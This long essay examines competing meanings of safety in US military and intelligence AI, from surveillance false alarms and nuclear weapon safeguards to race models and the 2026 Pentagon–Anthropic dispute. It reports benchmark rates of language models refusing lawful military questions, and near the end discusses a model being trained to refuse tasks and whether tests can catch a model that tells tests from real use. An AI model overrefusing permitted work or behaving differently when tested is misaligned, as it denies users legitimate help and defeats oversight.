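In 2015 The Intercept published NSA slides about Skynet, a program that scored phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and movements resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. In one test it had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent while missing half the couriers. At that rate, the 55 million phone records in the NSA's larger test set would produce about 99,000 false alarms. One of the people it scored highest was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to interview militants. No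 public evidence shows that the US used these scores to choose whom to kill.

Innocent people who are flagged may face extra questions at an airport, lose a job that needs a security clearance or, in a war, end up on a list of possible targets, depending on who acts on the flag. The harm can last for years, even without AI. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport two months later. The government did not admit the mistake until her lawsuit came to trial in December 2013.

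### Surveillance as a safety question

Even perfect software would have to examine 9,999,900 innocent people to find 100 threats in a population of 10 million. Much of the dispute over AI and surveillance is about whether examining innocent people is itself a harm. Anthropic has refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

Supporters of wide screening can argue that nobody is hurt when a computer reads a message and discards it without a person seeing it, and that screening might prevent a bombing. The argument is reasonable if the computer does discard the message. But agencies often keep data, and a later government can search it for other people, such as journalists or political opponents.

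A shortage of analysts used to limit surveillance. Reading ten minutes of material on each of 10 million people would take one person more than 800 working years. AI software can do it quickly, so any remaining limits have to come from the law.

The law permits a good deal of surveillance. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about Americans for approved purposes, according to interim guidance from 2024 summarised in DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*. A promise to avoid unlawful surveillance, such as the one in the White House memorandum of June 2026, therefore leaves open how much lawful surveillance is too much.

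### Making adversaries feel watched

Surveillance can deter an attack by convincing the attacker that the attack won't be a surprise. In the earlier deterrence formula, this lowers s, the attacker's chance of success. But the attacker has to know about the surveillance, and an agency that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. The adversary can then change its codes, arrest the informant or learn which movements the software looks for.

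The US and Britain accepted some of that risk when they publicised intelligence about Russia's plans before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The disclosures didn't prevent the invasion, but they helped persuade allies and made Russia's pretexts less convincing. Vladimir Putin apparently cared less about surprise than the two governments had hoped. One failure doesn't prove that the method never works, and successes would be hard to spot because a leader who cancels an attack is unlikely to announce it.

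Being watched can also deter people who have done nothing wrong. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles is legal, but fear of surveillance seems to have kept some people away.

### Analysts who can say no

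ODNI's main rules for AI are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, which took effect in January 2025. It makes intelligence staff responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and requires them to be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. Anyone who receives data that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told so, perhaps by a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

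Analysts can challenge a finding only if they can see what it is based on. The directive requires agencies to keep data traceable through AI systems "to the maximum extent practicable", which is a weak requirement for language models. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically and list their models in a shared registry. Most of these rules don't cover free public tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

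An analyst may need to resist people as well as software. Directive 203 forbids shaping assessments to suit a policy, and ODNI has an ombuds, an official who confidentially hears complaints about bias or political pressure. Analysts at other agencies must usually try their own agency's procedures first. If a supervisor tells an analyst to accept the model's answer because the White House likes it, the ombuds may be a more useful safeguard than the watermark.

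Legal authority is the other form of control. Directive 505 calls for special guidance on using AI to analyse information about "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Foreigners abroad have much weaker protection, although they are the most likely to end up on a target list because of a wrong assessment.

### The 2020 principles and the rules since

In July 2020 the Intelligence Community, as the 18 agencies call themselves, published six principles for AI, covering respect for law and rights, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human judgement, security, and sound science. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, said that the agencies could not use such technology "without recognizing and acting on its ethical implications", according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). He now runs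 the CIA, where he has argued for "smart risks", a position that is compatible with his earlier one but clearly differs in emphasis.

The principles are too general to settle many cases, but they have some legal force. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces a federal law that requires ODNI's AI policies to be consistent with them "or any successor guidance". A director could therefore change what the law requires by replacing the principles. Amendments in December 2025 also require testing standards that are proportionate to risk and cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance.

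| 2020 principle | Later rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for law, dignity and rights | Privacy safeguards and impact assessments | The assessments follow a 2024 framework that the White House appears to have withdrawn |
| "Appropriate transparency" towards the public | Audits, a model registry and labels on AI-produced data | Agencies can keep all of these internal |
| Human judgement, especially where constitutional rights are at stake | Staff can challenge or reject AI findings | Who decides when a challenge is appropriate |
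| Reliability, security and accuracy | Testing in proportion to risk, with continued checks | Agencies can waive minimum risk practices if they report it within three days |

The later rules are more useful than the principles because an auditor can check whether a model is in a registry, but not whether an agency has respected human dignity. Their weakness is in what they rely on. Directive 505 takes its minimum risk practices from a 2024 presidential memorandum and its companion framework, but the June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

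The White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, by 3 September 2026. No such policy appears to have become public by early December. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026), issued a week after the June memorandum, deals with cybersecurity in these systems. Agencies may be following a new policy that outsiders can't see, or still using practices whose original basis no longer exists.

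### What outsiders can check

Agencies have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the signs that a system looks for would help terrorists evade it. But secrecy also hides mistakes, and only a few people outside an agency can look for them.

| Who checks | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's classified files and staff | The president can dismiss them |
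| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Government applications and reports of violations | It usually hears only the government's side, and most spying abroad is outside its remit |
| Intelligence committees in Congress | Secret briefings, budgets and reports | They depend heavily on what agencies tell them, and can reveal little |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence in lawsuits | People rarely know they were watched, and the government can claim state secrecy |
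| Journalists and researchers | Published, declassified or leaked documents | They can't test the systems |

Secret oversight can work. In May 2023, the government released a surveillance court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign-intelligence database. The court had written the opinion more than a year earlier, so somebody with access had counted the searches before the public learned of them.

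People under surveillance have difficulty challenging it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their calls. The programme's secrecy made that almost impossible to prove. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, which left it with too few members to make formal decisions.

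The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, could give Congress more information about how agencies use AI. ODNI would have to review how agencies use AI to support lethal targeting, and report which tools they use and whether a person must check the results before anyone shares them. Intelligence that could inform a strike would carry a visible label naming the AI system and describing what it did. Agencies would also have to tell congressional committees twice a year about new uses of AI they were considering, though only in classified reports.

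The bill would also create a system for tracking AI incidents, but it defines an incident in security terms, as a compromise to a system's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition would clearly cover a hacker altering a watchlist, but probably not software flagging 10,000 innocent people while working as designed. Agencies could publish how many people a system flagged and how many of the flags proved correct. The public would then learn a lot about the harm without terrorists learning much about how to avoid detection.

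## Whether one system can be safe in every sense

If an intelligence agency published how many of its flags proved correct, it would help the people it wrongly suspects and lose little as a deterrent. Serving two senses of safety at once is usually harder. Nuclear weapons must deter an enemy every day without ever going off by accident, and the people who look after them have the longest experience of trying to meet both demands.

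### Always and never

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem. The "always" requirement serves deterrence, because an enemy who expected duds might risk an attack. The "never" requirement rules out accidents and any use the president didn't order.

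Scott Sagan, who studied Cold War accidents, thought politicians had asked commanders for the impossible. According to a passage from his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, American forces had to be able to hit a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, even after suffering a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident. Sagan concludes that the commanders did worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

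The two demands conflict because most things that make a weapon harder to fire by accident also make it harder to fire on purpose.

| Measure | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Code lock (permissive action link) | Nobody can arm the weapon without a code | The weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive |
| Two-person rule | Nobody works on a weapon alone, and each person must be able to spot the other's mistakes | More trained staff |
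| Strong link | A switch blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives one complex signal, which a person must enter | One more part that has to work |
| Weak link | A part the weapon needs breaks early in a fire or crash, before the strong link can fail | Damage can turn the weapon into a dud |
| Insensitive explosive | The explosive around the nuclear core resists shock and heat | It is heavier and takes up more space, so some warheads don't have it |

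The department also limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before anyone arms a weapon. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For an arsenal of 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows about a 1 in 250,000 chance that at least one will detonate accidentally in normal conditions over its lifetime.

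Nobody could show this with trials alone, because it would take about three billion of them without a failure. Engineers rely mainly on physical arguments, such as that lightning is extremely unlikely to reproduce the pattern of long and short pulses that opens a strong link. Like Nancy Leveson, the Department of Defense separates safety from reliability. Reliability concerns what must work in the conditions the designers expect, while safety concerns how the weapon fails, including in a burning aircraft.

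### How close the accidents came

In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of the newest weapons detonating accidentally "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each.

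One bomb went through almost the whole sequence for a real attack as it fell. The aircraft's break-up pulled out a safety pin, the parachute opened, and the bomb sent its firing signal when it hit the ground. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapon's safety, who said switches of this kind had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents. In the second bomb, the crash turned the switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside it.

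One Sandia engineer remarked that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed". Admiral Crowe used nearly the same words about Aegis after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

The military didn't always welcome attempts to fix such problems. When Sandia proposed devices, which it called "goofproofers", to stop a missile from arming until it sensed it was in flight, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this story from a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official. Stevens also describes a removable part that the Navy kept separate from the nuclear weapons on its ships until somebody decided to fire them. For submarine missiles, this precaution was "intolerable" because it reduced readiness.

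Safety and readiness didn't always conflict, however. Two years before Goldsboro, the general in charge of the bombers had proposed getting rid of the cords that would pull out the safety pins in that accident. Crews used the cords to pull the pins, but he thought other arrangements would work better in operations.

In the 1970s Sandia found that it couldn't calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a fire or crash. Senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvements were enough because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, but that record was weak evidence of safety. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if every one had been a fair test, 32 accidents without a detonation would only show that the chance per accident is below about 9 percent, while the limit is one in a million.

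Presidents have also given up some control for readiness. Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he worried about "something foolish down the chain of command". He kept the order secret, so it couldn't deter a war, though it might have helped to win one. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states which let junior commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended nuclear war more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. Control could also be loosest when mistakes are most likely. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, some states may favour readiness more as a crisis gets worse, because their weapons must not fail when they need them most.

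### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is probably the strong link, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the rest of the weapon. A drone's software might be impossible to verify, but engineers can put a simple lock between it and the warhead that opens only for a code that a person sends. The software can't leak or guess a code it never had. The two-person rule also works for AI, provided the second person can detect a mistake.

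Nuclear engineers also consider how a weapon might behave in the worst case. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance isn't enough for AI in nuclear command, where small errors can be catastrophic, and that officials need guarantees about worst-case behaviour. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time might still fail in a situation where an error would do the most harm.

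Other parts of the nuclear approach don't transfer well to AI. A bomb does nothing for almost its entire life, so its designers can treat "off" as the safe state. An air-defence system that switches itself off when it can't interpret its data may get the crew killed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Maven's users ask it for many different things. If such a system handled ten million requests a day and failed badly on one in a million, it would fail badly ten times a day.

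A lock can keep a weapon from firing until a person enters a code, but it can't detect whether a bad recommendation misled that person.

*Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares Eisenhower's order with cyber defence, where defenders may also need authority in advance because there is no time to ask for it. An automatic air-defence mode gives software a similar kind of advance permission.

### When a ship should fire

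Return to the cruiser with an unidentified aircraft approaching. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, W the cost of shooting down an innocent one and M the cost of missing an attacker. Firing costs (1 − p) × W on average, and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is therefore right when

p > W / (W + M)

| What the captain fears more | W | M | Fire when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
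| An attack on the ship | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Killing innocent passengers | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose two captains have equally accurate software, and each sees a reported 40 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile. One captain fires and the other doesn't. Both would say they had made the safe choice.

As rough numbers, Flight 655 carried 290 people, and the attack on the Stark killed 37. A captain who expected losses like these and valued every life equally would fire only if p was above 0.89. If he valued each sailor's life as much as ten civilian lives, the threshold would fall to 0.44. When the object on the radar is plainly a missile with nobody on board, W and the threshold are both close to zero, which is a good reason to let Phalanx fire automatically.

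Deterrence can raise or lower the threshold. A successful attack may encourage more attacks, which raises M, but shooting down an airliner may start a war or drive away allies, which raises W.

The revised rules that American commanders received after the attack on the Stark in effect gave M more weight. But those rules alone don't explain the shooting down of Flight 655. The Vincennes crew thought a military aircraft was descending towards them, so p probably seemed high enough to justify firing under almost any threshold. The formula is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate.

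Better software helps both captains. Suppose the software gives each aircraft a score, and attackers tend to score higher than innocent aircraft, but the two groups' scores overlap. In the example below, each group's scores follow a bell curve. The averages are two standard deviations apart with the weaker software and four with the better software. Each captain meets 1,000 innocent aircraft and 1,000 attackers.

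| Software | Fire when p is above | Innocent aircraft shot down | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.1 | 539 | 18 |
| Weaker | 0.9 | 18 | 539 |
| Better | 0.1 | 73 | 5 |
| Better | 0.9 | 5 | 73 |

With the weaker software, the captains disagree about 521 of the 1,000 innocent aircraft. With the better software, they disagree about only 68. Those 68 aircraft still have passengers, and only perfect software would end the argument about them. (In peacetime nearly every aircraft is innocent, so it would take much stronger evidence to reach the same p.)

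Somebody has to choose W and M. If a company delivers the software with a default threshold and nobody changes it, the company has decided how many passengers a sailor is worth, perhaps without noticing. Human control over this choice may matter more than having an officer approve each shot, because the officer has a few minutes at most, while people could debate the threshold for years.

### Whether good AI is safe AI

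Some people in the field doubt there is much of a conflict. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that setting safety against performance is a "false dichotomy", and that "Good AI is Safe AI". He says accurate systems make fewer errors and put fewer bystanders at risk. He wants the Pentagon to test and approve each model for a specific use, and opposes labelling any model "safe for government" in general.

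The better software in the example above supports his argument, since it reduced both kinds of error at both thresholds. But the argument is strongest for mistakes, and applies less to civilian deaths in accurate strikes on the right targets or to the question of who should set the threshold.

It also leaves out time. He begins with a scene from *The Hunt for Red October* in which a Soviet captain switches off his torpedoes' safety features to gain an edge, and one torpedo turns back and sinks his own submarine. The story is a fair warning about skipping safety measures, but it also shows why people skip them. The captain was in a hurry and thought safety was slowing him down.

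*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety slows teams down. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams, from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

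Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

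If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More rivals and more enmity both make disaster more likely in this model. Information can also raise the risk. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader does so if it can see a rival close behind. When μ is large, shortcuts gain a team little compared with skill, so the teams choose to be safe and "good AI is safe AI" is roughly true.

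*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait and learn, whereas everyone moves once in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying the more capable version makes a state more likely to win the race, but it also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely. Each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

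A small safety improvement can increase the overall risk if it leads rival states to deploy a technology sooner. In an example with fairly low enmity, if the most capable version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back while one of them is ahead. If engineers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises. Large improvements still help, because once both states are going to deploy anyway, further safety gains can only reduce the risk. These figures assume the states act in the least dangerous way they could, so real rivals might do worse.

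*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a state that is behind gambles on risky technology when enmity is high and it has a real chance of catching up. If it does catch up, it can be more careful, so a close race may be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that a close rival makes the leader more reckless. The models differ partly because states that can wait can benefit from doing so.

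Alex Karp could find some support in this model. When the weaker state is so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning, it tends to give up, and the overall risk is often at its lowest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the argument people make from such superiority, that the strongest country deters attack and so slowing down for safety checks leaves it vulnerable. But the model supports this argument only if the lead is overwhelming. A smaller lead over a hostile rival could make that rival desperate enough to gamble, which is when the race is most dangerous.

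*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some similar evidence from people. Players who were losing were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Their appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. The game was simple, however, and governments have more to lose than its players did.

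Both models assume that safety reduces speed or performance, and show what may follow if it does. They therefore don't refute the claim that good AI is safe AI. There is some support for the assumption, since running thousands of trials without a failure takes time, and Pete Hegseth's willingness to accept more risk in procurement suggests that the Pentagon also believes in the trade-off.

### Refusing a lawful request

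When a language model refuses to answer a soldier's lawful question, the company that trained it may count the refusal as harm prevented, while the soldier counts it as a failure. Refusal rates range from zero for most models in *ARMOR 2025* to 98.2 percent for the model that refused most often in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*.

The gap is partly deliberate, because *ARMOR 2025* screened its multiple-choice questions by hand to keep out violence. Even so, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have set off some refusals, and one Chinese model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused questions about the law of neutrality. The test counts every refusal as a failure. Since all its questions are legitimate, a model that would help with anything, including a war crime, could get a perfect score for refusals. The developers want models that still refuse unlawful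 requests, but this test can't show whether a model does.

The firing formula also applies to refusals. Let p be the chance that the person asking is dangerous, W the harm done by refusing an honest person and M the harm done by helping a dangerous one. If M is 1,000 times W, the model should refuse whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. It should therefore refuse questions about explosives on a public website where one in 500 people asking is dangerous, but answer them on a military network where one in 100,000 is. A company that knew who was asking could give opposite answers to the same question without changing its view of safety.

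Knowing who the user is doesn't resolve every dispute, because a supplier may object to a use regardless of who is asking, as Anthropic does with mass domestic surveillance. A better model wouldn't resolve that disagreement either, because it isn't about a technical error.

### Where the senses meet and part

One system can come close to satisfying all four senses if its job is narrow enough. Phalanx, guarding a warship far from shore, is about the best example. It attacks fast missiles that carry no people, few bystanders are nearby, the crew can stop it, and an enemy who knows it works has less reason to fire. If similar software controlled a drone over a crowded town, nearly every pair of senses could conflict.

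| Pair | They support each other when | They conflict when |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and reliability | The adversary has seen the system work | A state fields a system before testing it, or hides faults to look strong |
| Deterrence and harm prevention | The threat prevents a war, and precise weapons spare civilians | The threat depends on hurting civilians, or fear provokes an attack |
| Deterrence and human control | Leaders can call off a strike, so an adversary that backs down is safe | A state makes its threat believable by giving up the power to stop |
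| Reliability and harm prevention | The likely harm comes from malfunctions and mistaken targets | The system accurately hits people it should not, or refuses lawful requests to avoid misuse |
| Reliability and human control | Predictable behaviour lets people foresee and correct what the system does | Human approval is too slow, or a good record makes people stop checking |
| Harm prevention and human control | A person has the time and information to notice civilians and hold fire | The person makes more mistakes than the machine, or approves an unlawful strike |

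## The United States dispute over who sets the limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought in public over who should choose between two senses of safety when they conflict. By then the government had largely stopped using the word "safety" in its main policies on military AI.

### How the official vocabulary changed

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which treated safety roughly as engineers do. They required AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system needed "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department had to test its safety, security and effectiveness within them. A governable system needed a way for the military to deactivate it if it behaved in unintended ways.

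President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), from October 2024, had "safety" in its title. A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or take people out of the decisions leading to a nuclear launch. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained oversight. Some of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, but others, such as the one on untested casualty estimates, seem to have gone further than the law.

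In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the Department of War's senior leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Under the heading "Responsible AI", he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" or with usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use".

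Hegseth's judgement about risk may well be right for software that fills out travel forms. But he applies it to everything from paperwork to "kill chain execution", without estimating either risk.

On 5 June the White House issued NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the older memorandum outdated and full of "ideological mandates". The public text of NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't contain the word "safety".

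| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, in brief | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Whether the required task harms the wrong people |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | The same |
| Steerability | Shaping a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives | Whose objectives |
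| Controllability | Monitoring a system and its results, and correcting it as needed | Who does this, and whether they can act before a weapon hits |

Leaving out the word isn't necessarily a fault. ISO/IEC also tell standards writers to avoid "safe" and use more specific terms, as these four are. NSPM-11 also orders common testing methods and research into all four properties. But none of the four covers harm done by a system that works as intended. The memorandum mentions civilian harm only in its opening section, as something AI can help to minimise.

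Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, is harsher, saying the new text only "pays lip service" to rights. That seems a little unfair to the sections on testing, but NSPM-11 contains no list of prohibited uses to replace the old one. Its main limits are existing law and policy.

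### When a supplier's restriction is a hazard

NSPM-11 has a section on "assurance", meaning evidence and contractual guarantees that a system will behave as its user needs and stay available. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The memorandum groups companies with adversaries because losing the software in the middle of an operation harms a soldier in much the same way whichever of them switched it off.

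An engineer could reach the same conclusion from a hazard log. Suppose a model fails for technical reasons once in 1,000 uses and refuses one lawful request in 50. Troops would then go without its help about 21 times in 1,000, 20 of them because of refusals. Eliminating the refusals would therefore improve reliability far more than fixing the technical faults. On this view, a restriction that the supplier regards as a safety measure is the main danger.

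The argument is much stronger for some restrictions than for others.

| Restriction | What happens when a user attempts a forbidden use | How the restriction can end |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The supplier can stop or alter the system during an operation | The supplier gives up its access |
| Trained refusal | The model declines, and may decline some permitted requests too | The supplier trains a different model |
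| Contract clause | The model may do the task anyway, and the supplier can object or sue | Both sides agree to new terms |

NSPM-11 plainly rules out remote control. It could also rule out trained refusals, if refusing counts as degrading the system. Whether it rules out contract clauses is least clear, since a right to sue doesn't provide a technical ability to stop anything, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule deals with such clauses separately.

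NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, drew contractors' attention to this clause, which doesn't define how many disagreements make a pattern. A supplier may therefore hesitate to propose any limit.

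Buying from several companies reduces part of the danger, because two suppliers' systems will seldom break down at the same time. But a second supplier doesn't help when it refuses the same task as the first, so the Pentagon needs suppliers with different rules as well as different systems.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's limits predated the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025,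 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the same two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email on 15 January, he told the Pentagon that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" its operational expertise.

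On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production the country needs. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as too dangerous to use and as essential to the country.

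Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops".

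Amodei and Hegseth were both talking about safety, but Amodei meant that the system might fail or harm innocent people, while Hegseth meant that soldiers might die without the system.

The war with Iran began the next day, while the military was still using Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for tasks including "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school at Minab, he said he did not know. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. Without that information, the company can't enforce its own limits, so the limits are less of a threat to the Pentagon and protect other people less.

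### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
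| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by 2–1 |
| Main reason | No real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and strong evidence of retaliation for criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear what Anthropic might build into Claude |

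The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found no support for this. Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the model doesn't change on its own. To alter Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

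The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. She also pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That email is hard to reconcile with a suspicion of sabotage.

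The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Henderson dissented in September.

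Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could do this without a back door, because it trains every new version of Claude and could train the next one to refuse whatever it had failed to exclude by contract.

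Testing could catch a refusal of that kind if it were common enough. By the same arithmetic as for fuzes and drones, testers would need to send about 30,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a refusal that occurs once in 10,000. A computer can send that many quickly, but the test is valid only if the model can't tell the test requests from real operations. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models also leaves less time for testing.

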